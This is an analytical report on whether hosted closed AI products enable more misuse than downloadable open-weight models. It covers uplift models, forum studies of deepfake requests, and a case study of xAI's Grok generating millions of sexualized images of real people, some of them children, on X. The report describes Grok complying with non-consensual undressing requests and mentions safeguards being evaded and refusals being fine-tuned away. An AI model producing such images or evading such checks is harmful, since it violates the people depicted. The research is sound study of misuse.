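# When closed AI products enable more misuse than open-weight models

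## What are open weights, closed products and misuse uplift?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run privately and alter. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and other people can use it only through the developer's services, such as ChatGPT. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether developers should release powerful models openly. Much of the disagreement is about misuse, such as fraud, sexual images of real people, hacking, or help with building weapons. The worry is usually about open-weight models, because a developer cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy or take it back.

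That worry was prominent in 2026. In September Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, published a report on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to build more open models. Washington debated banning open weights but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

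Few people in the dispute over open weights ask whether a company's product, with its weights kept private, might enable more misuse than a model with downloadable weights. Answering that question requires distinguishing the model from the product.

### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model turns a request into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until its predictions are good. Image generators have weights too. After training, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and a program to run it has the model. They can also change how the model behaves by training it further on new examples, which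 is called fine-tuning.

A model can have open weights without being open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, reserves the term "open source" for AI that people are free to use, study, modify and share (*Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better*, 2026). Its definition also requires a recipe for the training data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that included one. The distinction matters little for misuse, because a person who wants to abuse a model needs the weights but not the data recipe.

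How hard a model is to run depends first on its size. The memory it needs is roughly the number of weights times the bytes per weight. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, so it needs about 405 gigabytes at one byte per weight and 810 gigabytes at two. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the hardware for the one-byte version at eight Nvidia H100 chips of about $25,000 each, or at least $200,000 before servers, electricity and maintenance. Hardware remains an obstacle for newer models. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a minimum of 217 gigabytes for the model in its title and calls the hardware barrier brutal.

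There are many ways to avoid this expense, though. Small versions of DeepSeek's R1 model ran on a personal computer in early 2025, and Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that some current open models are small enough for a personal device. People can also rent machines by the hour, or pay a hosting company for each token (the fragments of text that models read and write). Solaiman and colleagues listed a million tokens of output from the open DeepSeek v3 at $1.10, when the closed GPT-4 cost $30. So the expense argument holds for people who want to run the largest open models on their own machines, but it is weak for nearly everyone else. Users still need the skill and patience to set the model up.

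### What a company adds

A company that turns a model into a product spares users that work. It pays for the servers, often offers some free use, and replaces the programming with a text box or a button. In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Irene Solaiman, the lead author of *Beyond Release*, asked an audience that had come to hear about the release of AI models how many of them had used a language model through an app and how many had hosted one. "Far fewer", she remarked of the second group. The company also distributes the product through an app store or inside a service that people already use, and so reaches users who would never have looked for a model.

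The same company can also control use by requiring accounts, limiting how much each user generates, filtering requests and outputs, keeping logs, and banning people. *Media Monitor* reports that Anthropic screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut accounts down. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) sorts such safeguards into three layers: training the model to refuse harmful requests, adding filters when a company builds the model into a product, and monitoring what happens after launch. A downloaded model comes with only the training, and researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests.

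None of this makes a hosted product safe. The company chooses which safeguards to install and how strictly to set them, and determined users get past many of them. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

### The gradient of release

Developers had been releasing models in half-open ways for years before anyone laid the options out in order. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, did so after studying the systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022. She worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models and funded the research. Her gradient has six levels:

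- Fully closed: only the developer can use the system. Google's image generator Imagen began this way.
- Gradual or staged: the developer releases the system in steps and looks for misuse in between. OpenAI published GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months in 2019.
- Hosted: people use the model on the developer's servers through a simple interface, as with the image generator Midjourney.
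- Cloud-based or API: programmers send requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API), as with OpenAI's GPT-3.
- Downloadable: outsiders can take the weights, sometimes after asking permission. Meta's OPT-175B is an example.
- Fully open: outsiders get the weights, the training data, the code and the documentation. More than a thousand researchers built the language model BLOOM in this way.

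A system can become more open against its maker's wishes. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and release the weights later, but the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted launch.

In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) still cites Solaiman for the idea that openness is a spectrum. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes release tiers that depend on a risk assessment. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from Thinking Machines, a laboratory that publishes open models, favours release in stages because the final step is irreversible.

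The gradient measures how much of a system outsiders can access, which doesn't always match how easy the system is to use. A hosted chatbot is nearer the closed end than an API, yet even a child can use it, while using the API takes programming skill. Solaiman recognized this problem, observing that ChatGPT's friendly design raised concerns about misuse and that ordinary computers were unlikely to run large downloadable models. But the same paper counts an easy interface as a step "towards further openness", which puts ease of use and openness back on the same scale.

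Two years later, *Beyond Release* distinguished whether a system is available from whether it is accessible, meaning whether people can in practice use what the developer has released. Solaiman and colleagues divided access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability, and utility (whether the system does what the user needs, in the right language or medium). They noted that a good interface can make both open and closed models more accessible to malicious people with little computer literacy.

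### Two questions in one phrase

"Open versus closed" therefore runs together who holds the weights and how easy the thing is to use. Crossing the two gives four cases.

| | Raw model, for people who write software | Finished product, for anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | GLM-5.3's files, on the user's own or rented machines | DeepSeek's chatbot app, running models that DeepSeek also offers for download |
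| Closed weights | A Claude model through Anthropic's API | ChatGPT |

In public debate, people mostly compare GLM-5.3's files with ChatGPT, which differ both in whether the weights are open and in whether the user gets a finished product or a raw model. If ChatGPT enabled more of some kind of fraud, the reason might be that it is easy to use, in which case DeepSeek's app should enable a good deal of it too and the Claude API rather less. Or the reason might be that OpenAI's model is better, in which case a competent fraudster would get as much from OpenAI's API as from the app. Studying the two mixed cases, the open product and the closed raw model, makes it possible to tell these explanations apart.

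Misuse is harder to attribute to either open weights or closed products when someone builds an app on downloaded weights. The harm comes through a finished product, but the release of the weights made that product possible. Many "undressing" apps, which produce fake nudes from ordinary photographs, raise this difficulty.

### Misuse uplift

Misuse uplift is how much more harm a person can do with a tool than with the best alternative available to them. For example, an employee might want to claim expenses for a dinner that never happened. With a photo editor, some skill and a free evening, he can forge a receipt. An image generator can make one in a minute. The uplift is his gain over using the photo editor, which might be a more convincing receipt, or five receipts instead of one. If he wouldn't have attempted the forgery with a photo editor, the uplift is the full amount of the false claim.

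Measuring misuse by a group of people requires separating three quantities: how many harmful acts they commit, how severe each act is, and how much of the total harm would not have happened without the AI tool. Suppose the staff of a large firm submit 20 forged receipts a year, worth $60 on average, so the firm loses $1,200. A hosted image generator then becomes available, and the next year they submit 200 forgeries worth $40 on average, for a loss of $8,000. The average forgery is less severe, but the total loss is more than six times as large. The added harm is $6,800, because the firm would have lost $1,200 anyway.

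Unlike financial losses, most harms are hard to add up. There is no agreed way to weigh a thousand humiliating fake images against one attack on a hospital's computers, so there may be no common scale for comparing a tool that multiplies small harms with one that makes a rare harm much worse. Comparisons are most reliable within a single kind of harm.

A study of misuse can mislead if it doesn't compare a model with the alternatives. A paper from researchers at MIT looked at what people could learn about biological weapons from language models, but did not compare it with what they could find online. According to Stanford HAI, RAND and OpenAI later ran studies that made this comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with the internet alone. Those results are from early 2024 and should not reassure anyone about current models. By late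 2025, Bengio and colleagues write, three leading developers could no longer rule out that their new models might help someone make such a weapon. The comparison is still necessary, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) includes it in a framework for assessing marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond closed models or existing technology.

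### How far open models trail closed ones

For someone who wants to misuse a closed product, the best alternative may well be an open model, so it matters how good open models are. In general ability, they are a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the leading open models' scores on a common index with the dates when a publicly available closed model first matched them. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap may be longer.

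Other measures roughly agree. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put open models' average lag since January 2026 at four months. According to *Media Monitor*, MIT Technology Review reported in October that the top eight models on a leaderboard from the company Artificial Analysis were all closed, and that open models trailed by only a few months. The order changes with each round of releases. Six weeks earlier, Mozilla had found that the top four models on the company's index were closed and the next four were open.

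Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depend more on the test used than on the month of measurement. An analysis from earlier in 2026, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 at the long end of the four-to-seven-month range.

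A lag this short can still be decisive for an attack that only the newest models can carry out. It hardly matters for forging a receipt or writing a threatening letter, because open models have long been good enough to do both. If closed products add more harm of this kind, it is unlikely to be because their models are more capable.

### The claim under test

The obvious starting assumption is that open and closed models differ little in how much they help misuse. According to Princeton Engineering (2024), a group convened by Princeton and Stanford researchers found "very little evidence" that open language models helped bad actors more than closed ones did, or even more than tools without AI. This report examines a stronger and narrower claim, that closed products sometimes enable more misuse than open-weight models.

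For a given kind of harm and group of users, let H(closed) be the harm those users would do if only the closed product existed, H(open) the harm if only the open weights existed, and H(both) the harm if both existed. Older tools, such as photo editors, are available in all three cases. The closed product then adds harm of H(both) − H(open), and the open weights add H(both) − H(closed). H(both) cancels when the two are compared, so the closed product adds more harm whenever H(closed) is greater than H(open).

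Suppose forgeries at the invented firm would cost $2,000 a year with only the open model available, $8,000 with only the hosted generator, and $8,300 with both. The generator then adds $6,300 and the open model adds $300. If the staff were skilled programmers willing to set up the open model themselves, H(open) might be close to $8,000, and the two tools would add nearly the same amount. The calculation thus accounts for displacement, the move of misusers to another tool when one disappears. H(open) must also include misuse of apps that others build on the released weights. Omitting it would bias the result against closed products.

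The claim is that, for some harms and some users, the closed product adds more harm than the open weights do, or H(closed) > H(open).

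## Why might an easy product cause more misuse than weights anyone can download?

If H(closed) exceeds H(open), the most likely reason is that many people who want to do harm can use the product but can't or won't run the weights. The claim therefore depends largely on how hard it is to turn a released model into a working tool.

### From released to usable

Besides resourcing, technical usability and utility, Solaiman and colleagues consider scale, or what changes as more people gain access. They compared four models that led a Stanford leaderboard in early 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3 had open weights, while OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were closed.

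The $200,000 set-up was the minimum needed to run a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B. Running the model at full precision, with room for the longest inputs it accepts, took twelve H100s, or about $300,000. DeepSeek v3 needed eight chips of a more expensive type, which cost $256,000 in total. Renting enough H100s for the compressed Llama cost about $1,584 a day. But people willing to use a hosting company's servers could get a million tokens of Llama's output for about $16, close to the $15 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost.

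The four models were also similar in technical usability. Each had a text-box interface and an API, and outsiders could fine-tune all of them. Solaiman and colleagues conclude that similar considerations apply to open and closed models. That is convincing for ordinary use, but free interfaces to both kinds of model often have filters. If a filter blocks a misuser's request, they must find a more permissive host or run the weights privately. Running the weights means installing software, choosing a version that fits the machine and fixing whatever goes wrong. Using open weights therefore takes more skill for many misusers than for someone who wants help with an essay.

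The main difference in usefulness was that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted images as well as text, while the two open models accepted only text and code. A forger who wanted a model to examine a genuine receipt had to use one of the closed models. Language matters too. A model that writes fluent Swahili is useful to fraudsters who work in Swahili, and the company running it may have few people who can monitor them.

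Scale follows from the other three. A system that more people can use attracts more malicious people, and its provider has more traffic to monitor. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman cites the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump building on 1 January 2025, after working on his plan with ChatGPT. She attributes this to how easy ChatGPT is for a non-technical person to use, rather than to the model behind it. The case illustrates her point but doesn't prove it, because he might have managed with a search engine.

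### Cheaper small models

The six-figure hardware bills date from early 2025 and apply only to very large models. Epoch AI found that by August 2025, a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run open models as good as the best models of six to twelve months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) describes models small enough to run on personal machines as competitive with frontier models on many tasks.

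Cheaper machines can run smaller models. *OpenJarvis* (2026) lists a $999 Mac Mini and a $599 graphics card (April 2026 prices) that run models with up to nine billion weights. According to Verdict, Meta released the 30-billion-weight Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and told developers that it runs on a Mac or PC with one consumer graphics card. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, describes an experimental program that ran even a very large model on 25 gigabytes of memory, though slowly.

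The software is also easier to use. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) says programs such as Ollama and LM Studio have made it feasible for individuals to run strong models at home. But Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, a download page for the Meta model, warns that versions of the loading program from before 10 August 2026 will not load the files, and tells readers to type a command to check their version. A programmer can do that in a minute, but someone who has never typed a command may give up. For most kinds of misuse, then, the obstacle to running open weights in late 2026 is less the price of a machine than the knowledge and patience needed to set one up.

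### Five factors

Multiplying five quantities gives a rough estimate of misuse:

misuse = people with intent × share who get the tool working × attempts each × share of attempts not blocked × harm per output

An easy interface mostly raises the share of people who get the tool working. It can also raise the number of attempts, since a person who can try again in ten seconds will try more often than one who has to restart a program.

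Realism mainly affects how much harm each output does. A firm loses nothing to a forged receipt that its accounts department spots. A forger who gets a convincing receipt on the first try doesn't need to make another, so a more realistic tool could lead to fewer forgeries but a larger loss, which counting outputs alone would not reveal.

Price affects what share of people get started and how many attempts they make. A free allowance lets nearly anyone start using a hosted product, and a daily limit or a charge per image then restricts how much each person makes. People who run a model at home have to pay for the machine before they generate anything, but then pay almost nothing for each output. Solaiman and colleagues note that these users have no cap on how much they generate, and that the cost of large or high-quality jobs can deter malicious users. A hosted product therefore probably has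 more misusers than open weights do, but each of them probably misuses it less often.

When a company builds a generator into a social network, as xAI did with its chatbot Grok and the network X, more people form an intent to misuse it, because people who had no plan to make anything come across it. Each output also does more harm, because users can publish it to an audience immediately. Solaiman and colleagues make this second point about disinformation, whose effect depends on how many people it reaches.

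Safeguards determine what share of attempts get through, and some people may not try because they know the provider keeps logs. Neither safeguards nor provider logs limit misuse of a model that someone has retrained to comply and runs on a private machine. The factors interact, though, because a person whose request fails may reword it and try again. A filter that stops 80% of attempts will therefore reduce the number of harmful outputs by less than 80%.

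### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 people want to make some harmful kind of image. (All the figures here are invented.) Of these, 90% can use a hosted product, and they make 5 attempts each, or 450,000 in all. Only 2% can run open weights, but those 2,000 people make 20 attempts each and nothing blocks them, so they produce 40,000 images. That is about 9% of 450,000, so the product yields more harmful images unless it blocks about 91% of attempts.

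A blocking rate above 91% looks achievable for a company that works hard at it. As a rough comparison, Bengio and colleagues found that sophisticated attackers got through about half the time when given ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, safeguards of that quality would stop about 93% of single attempts, just enough for the product to yield less misuse than the open weights. Real attempts aren't independent, because a trick that works once will often work again. Ordinary users are also less skilled than those attackers, so the same safeguards might stop more of their attempts. A company with light filters would fall well short of 91%.

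The table counts harm in units of one output from the product.

| Assumptions | Harm through the product | Harm through open weights |
|---|---|---|
| The product blocks nothing | 450,000 | 40,000 |
| The product blocks 80% of attempts | 90,000 | 40,000 |
| The product blocks 95% of attempts | 22,500 | 40,000 |
| The product blocks 80%, and each output from open weights does three times the harm | 90,000 | 120,000 |
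| The product blocks 80%, and 5% of people can run open weights | 90,000 | 100,000 |

Open weights can do more harm even if they are misused less often, because people who run their own models can make things that a hosted product refuses outright. If the product blocks 80% of attempts, open weights do more harm when each of their outputs is more than 2.25 times as harmful as one of the product's. If the product blocks nothing, their outputs would have to be more than 11 times as harmful. Such ratios are quite possible where the worst material is far worse than the typical material, as with sexual images of children.

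Substitution could also reverse the result, because some people who lose the product might learn to run the weights. The 2% figure assumes that most of them give up instead. If the product blocks 80% of attempts, open weights lead to more misuse once more than 4.5% of people can run them and make 20 attempts each. Newcomers would probably make fewer attempts than the enthusiasts. If they made only 5 each, a further 10% of the whole group would have to learn to run the weights before the two routes led to equal misuse.

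The product's reach, however, can increase misuse. If seeing the button tempted another 50,000 people, who then behaved like the rest, the product would have to block 94% of attempts to keep misuse below the level from downloadable weights.

### Asking strangers for help

In the example, 45 times as many people can use the product as can run the weights, and that gap is the main reason the product causes more misuse. Two 2026 studies of 4chan, an anonymous forum, give some indirect evidence on whether such a gap exists. Both cover parts of the site where people ask strangers to make sexual fakes of a celebrity or somebody they know.

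Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, collected 282,154 posts from a long-running discussion between June and November 2025. They counted 17,702 requests for someone to generate an image, and 62 (0.4%) received an answer. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a different board, Adult Requests, for 41 days from late January 2026. They found 16,876 requests and matched 22.6% to a response.

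The two rates are far apart partly because the researchers measured different things. For ethical reasons, Medeiros and colleagues never looked at the images. They used software to label the text of each post, and they counted a request as answered only if a reply to it contained an image or a tool. This misses fakes posted elsewhere in the discussion or sent privately. Cui and colleagues used face recognition and counted a request as answered if the same face appeared in any fake in the same thread. Their method misses blurred or hidden faces, and they think the true rate is probably higher. It could also overcount, because a celebrity fake posted for another reason could be counted as an answer to a request for that celebrity. The settings also differ. Adult Requests is a board for requests, while Medeiros and colleagues studied a single recurring thread on a general board, where people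 mostly post fakes and talk about them.

Medeiros and colleagues take the unanswered requests as a sign that many people want these images and cannot make them. That is plausible, but the number of people asking is better evidence. Requests made up 21% of all posts on Adult Requests, even though other users of the site give away instructions. If running an open model were as easy as using an app, fewer people would post a photograph and wait for a stranger to respond.

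The share of requests that go unanswered is a better measure of the supply of volunteers than of how hard the software is to use. A request can fail because no volunteer is online, because the volunteers prefer other targets, or because they want money. Cui and colleagues identified 61 named users who had each posted at least five fakes. These users posted 4,981 in total, about a fifth of all the fakes on the board, and the busiest posted 780. Some set rules about whose pictures they would accept, and some used their free work to advertise paid commissions.

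People may also ask for reasons other than a lack of skill. Some may lack the hardware. An image generator such as SDXL needs about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, but the video model Wan 2.1 needs 24, which Cui and colleagues consider beyond many users. Asking is also free and takes less effort than learning, even for someone who could learn. Others may not want the files on their own computers, or may enjoy involving an audience. A person who gets no answer may still do the harm with a commercial app. People who can run a model don't need to ask, so counting requests cannot show what share of would-be abusers lack the skill. Neither study can confirm or refute a figure like the 2% in the example.

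The forums expose a weakness in the five-factor formula, which treats each person as working alone. One person who can run a model may serve hundreds who can't. Cui and colleagues ran fakes through a commercial detector, which attributed 42.4% of the wholly synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, all of them open models. The volunteers had brought open models to people who never installed anything. The share who "get the tool working" should include those people, so it is larger than the share who can run a model themselves.

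### The barrier keeps falling

One objection to the argument from skill is that other people keep making skill unnecessary, partly by teaching. In the discussion that Medeiros and colleagues studied, three-quarters of the requests for resources were for tools that would let people make images independently. Among the few users who posted under a name, 172 had posted fakes, and 71 of these had first appeared in some other role. Before posting fakes of their own, 40 of the 71 (56%) had dealt with a user who gave instructions. Without the matching figure for people who never began making fakes, this can't show that the teaching caused them to start. On Adult Requests, 17 of the 61 active volunteers also gave practical guidance.

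Ready-made tools make a bigger difference because one developer does the setup for everyone. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 "nudifier" tools built on open models, which let people with no technical background make a fake from an uploaded photo within minutes. Some commercial services charge as little as six cents an image, according to earlier research cited by Cui and colleagues. These services are also easy to find. Medeiros and colleagues found 54 commercial nudification apps promoted on six Reddit communities devoted to AI-generated sexual content, often by users who earned credits for recruiting others.

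Such apps could change the result of the worked example. Suppose a further 30% of the 100,000 people find an unfiltered app built on open weights and make 5 attempts each. They add 150,000 outputs, bringing the open total to 190,000. The hosted product now produces more outputs than the open weights only if it blocks less than about 58% of attempts. Without the apps, that threshold was 91%.

These apps are also hosted products, however, and have some of the same weak points, since they depend on payments and can lose their users. In October 2025 the app that people had promoted most in those Reddit communities gave itself the right to cancel users' credits, and promotion of it then fell sharply. Users of another app complained that it had vanished along with the credits they had bought, and someone replied with a link to an alternative. As long as the underlying weights are still available,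 a new developer can replace an app that closes.

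## What happened when Grok put image editing inside X?

Around the start of 2026, people on X, Elon Musk's social network, used Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI, to digitally undress women in photographs on a scale researchers had not seen before. This is the best-documented case of an easy-to-use hosted product multiplying a harm that open models already made possible. But several things changed within the same two weeks, and the published counts measure different things.

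### From editing button to paywall

People could use Grok in three ways, according to *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's findings from an investigation into both companies. They could tag @Grok in a public thread, and it would reply there publicly. They could also chat with Grok privately inside X, or use its separate app and website. Pictures made in those last two ways stayed private unless the user shared them.

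The @Grok account began offering image editing in about April 2025, well before December. In July, xAI introduced Grok Imagine, an image model that was better at keeping a person's face recognisable. Abuse had begun by May, when the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would undress women in public on X (cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026).

On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. A user hovered over a picture, clicked, and typed the change they wanted. X did not notify the person who had posted it, according to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025). The phone app had offered the same thing for months, but in a press-and-hold menu that was hard to notice, as Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025) points out.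 The new button took users to Grok's website, where they could download the result or post it to X. Musk advertised it on 25 December. (The Independent dates the feature to 29 December, which must be too late.)

On 28 December the @Grok account posted an apology for a picture of two girls, aged about 12 to 16, in sexualized clothing. Three days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Requests then rose sharply. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from the account between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

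One person affected was a 23-year-old student who had posted a photograph of herself with her boyfriend at a bar. On New Year's Day she found that one stranger had used Grok to remove him and put her in a bikini, and another had then asked for something skimpier. She and her friends reported the images to X and got no reply, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*, a reprint of a Bloomberg article.

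On 8 January X stopped people without a paid subscription from making images through the @Grok account. Many outlets give the date as 9 January, when users began to see a message about the restriction. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the feature had been free, with daily limits, and that the separate app stayed free. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* reported that a subscription at $8 a month restored access and that the resulting pictures still appeared in public. Fortune (2026) noted a possible benefit, that X holds subscribers' card details and could in theory identify them more easily.

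The paywall got most of the attention, but xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that on the same day it also began blocking the @Grok account from answering requests for sexualized fakes of identifiable people.

In mid-January X announced wider limits that would stop all users, including subscribers, from having the @Grok account show real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that on 14 January it also extended its block to private chats and the separate app. But Huo (2026) reported for NPR at the time that paying users in some countries could still undress people in private chats on X and that the separate app had no restrictions.

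### Did the limits hold?

Restrictions on Grok's image editing mostly worked on its public X account. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit, reports that the share of the account's images showing people in "minimal attire" fell from about half in late December to under 10% by 13 and 14 January. Conger and colleagues found that after the mid-January change, the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

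The paywall must have cut the number of images as well. Verified users had made 22% of them before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had carried on at the same rate and nobody new had subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78%. Combined with the fall in the share showing minimal attire, that would leave such images at about 4% of their earlier number. This is only a rough calculation, and X reported a much smaller reduction to the Privacy Commissioner, saying its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Commissioner objected that X had not made clear what total had fallen by half.

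In private, Grok continued to produce sexualized images much as before. Nine Reuters reporters sent it clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, but not nudity. They often added that the person did not consent. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. With so few requests, the drop from 82% to 67% could easily be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

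Other users of the separate app did want nudity. AI Forensics looked at two thousand Grok conversations and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. That proportion is weak evidence of what people typically make there, because outsiders can generally find a conversation only if its user has shared a link.

Later evidence is mixed but points to a decline in such images. In April 2026 NBC News found dozens of sexualized AI images of real women posted to X over the previous month. In June WIRED found dozens more among hundreds of public links to Grok's website, some showing full nudity, according to International Business Times' *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. These are not full counts, but in early January the @Grok account was producing dozens a minute. Researchers told WIRED that xAI's newer filters seemed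 to have reduced the undressing of real people, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about the filters.

By June xAI had also stopped non-paying users from making images in the main image section of its separate app. But the Privacy Commissioner concluded that the companies had not shown their safeguards worked. xAI said it could not reliably estimate how many harmful fakes the app had produced, so nobody knows how much abuse continued there.

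### Counting sexualized images

Besides the New York Times, three others estimated how much of the @Grok account's output was sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample from the 4.6 million images the account made over eleven days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, did the first large analysis for AI Forensics. Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, counted images from a single day.

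| Source | Images covered | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 4.4 million, 31 December to 8 January | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images from 1–7 January; reporters checked some by hand | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women |
| CCDH | 4.6 million, 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted analysis of 20,000 images picked at random | 65%, or 3.0 million, were sexualized; 101 in the sample showed children |
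| Bouchaud | 20,000, 25 December to 1 January | One AI model; a manual check of 100 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Count of the account's posts | 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or "nudifying" |

The gap between 1.8 million and 3.0 million comes mostly from different definitions. Conger and colleagues counted only women and tried to err on the low side. CCDH also counted men and children, and its definition included anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual.

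CCDH scaled its 101 sampled images of children up to 23,338, a number that news outlets repeated widely. Each image in the sample represents about 231 in the whole. A count of 101 rare items varies by about its square root, or 10, from one random sample to the next, so the 95% range is about 81 to 121 images in the sample, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 in the whole. The same calculation for the 3.0 million figure gives a margin of only about 1% either way.

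Errors in sorting the images could be much larger. If the software wrongly labelled one in every thousand other images as a sexualized image of a child, it would produce 20 false cases, a fifth of the 101. An error rate of one in two hundred would account for nearly all of them. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* quotes a CCDH spokesperson describing the sample as "manually reviewed", but the analysis is labelled AI-assisted in CCDH's own table, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. If people checked only the images the software flagged, they would have removed the false cases but missed any sexualized images of children that it overlooked, and the true number could be higher.

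Bouchaud's figures show how much depends on such choices. The AI model classified 2% of the 20,000 images, or about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked those by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%. Applying Bouchaud's rate to 4.6 million images would give about 7,000, far below the bottom of CCDH's range. The two samples cover different days and Bouchaud's was not random, so the lower figure doesn't refute the higher one. But it is reasonable to say "thousands, probably tens of thousands" rather than rely on 23,338.

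Counting swimwear brings in pictures that harmed nobody, such as Musk's picture of himself, but leaving it out would miss much of the harm, because a bikini may be the whole point of an abusive edit, as it was for the student in the bar. Engadget notes that CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its total mixes edited photographs of real people with pictures that Grok generated from text. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* reports that some adult performers were also asking Grok to undress their own photographs for publicity. The 3.0 million is therefore a count of sexualized images, and the number of non-consensual ones must be lower.

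It is probably not much lower. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok and found that 95% were replies, nearly all under someone else's post. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. Most people who used Grok this way were evidently not editing their own pictures.

Oh's figure of 6,700 sexualized images an hour comes to about 161,000 a day, less than the 200,000 implied by the New York Times estimate and the 273,000 implied by CCDH's. Her finding that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized is harder to accept, because it implies that the account posted about 7,900 images an hour, while Conger and colleagues' total works out to more than 20,000. Either Oh's collection missed many images or she collected them on a quiet day.

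### Was it worse than the deepfake sites?

Oh also compared Grok with the five other websites that carried the most material of this kind. The Bloomberg article says that they "averaged 79 new AI undressing images per hour". If each site averaged 79, the five together posted 395 an hour, and Grok posted 17 times as many as all of them combined. If 79 was the total for all five, Grok posted 85 times as many. Heise's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* treats 79 as the total, but offers no evidence beyond the Bloomberg article. An average for five websites more naturally means an average per website, and on either reading Grok posted at least 17 times as many as the five combined.

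Even the 17-fold figure probably overstates the difference in harm, because Oh's count for Grok included anything sexually suggestive, while the other sites' figure was for undressing. If only one in ten of Grok's images had been as explicit as the typical image on those sites, Grok would have posted 670 such images an hour against their 395, or about 1.7 times as many. The comparison also leaves out images that people made with undressing apps but never uploaded to any of the five sites.

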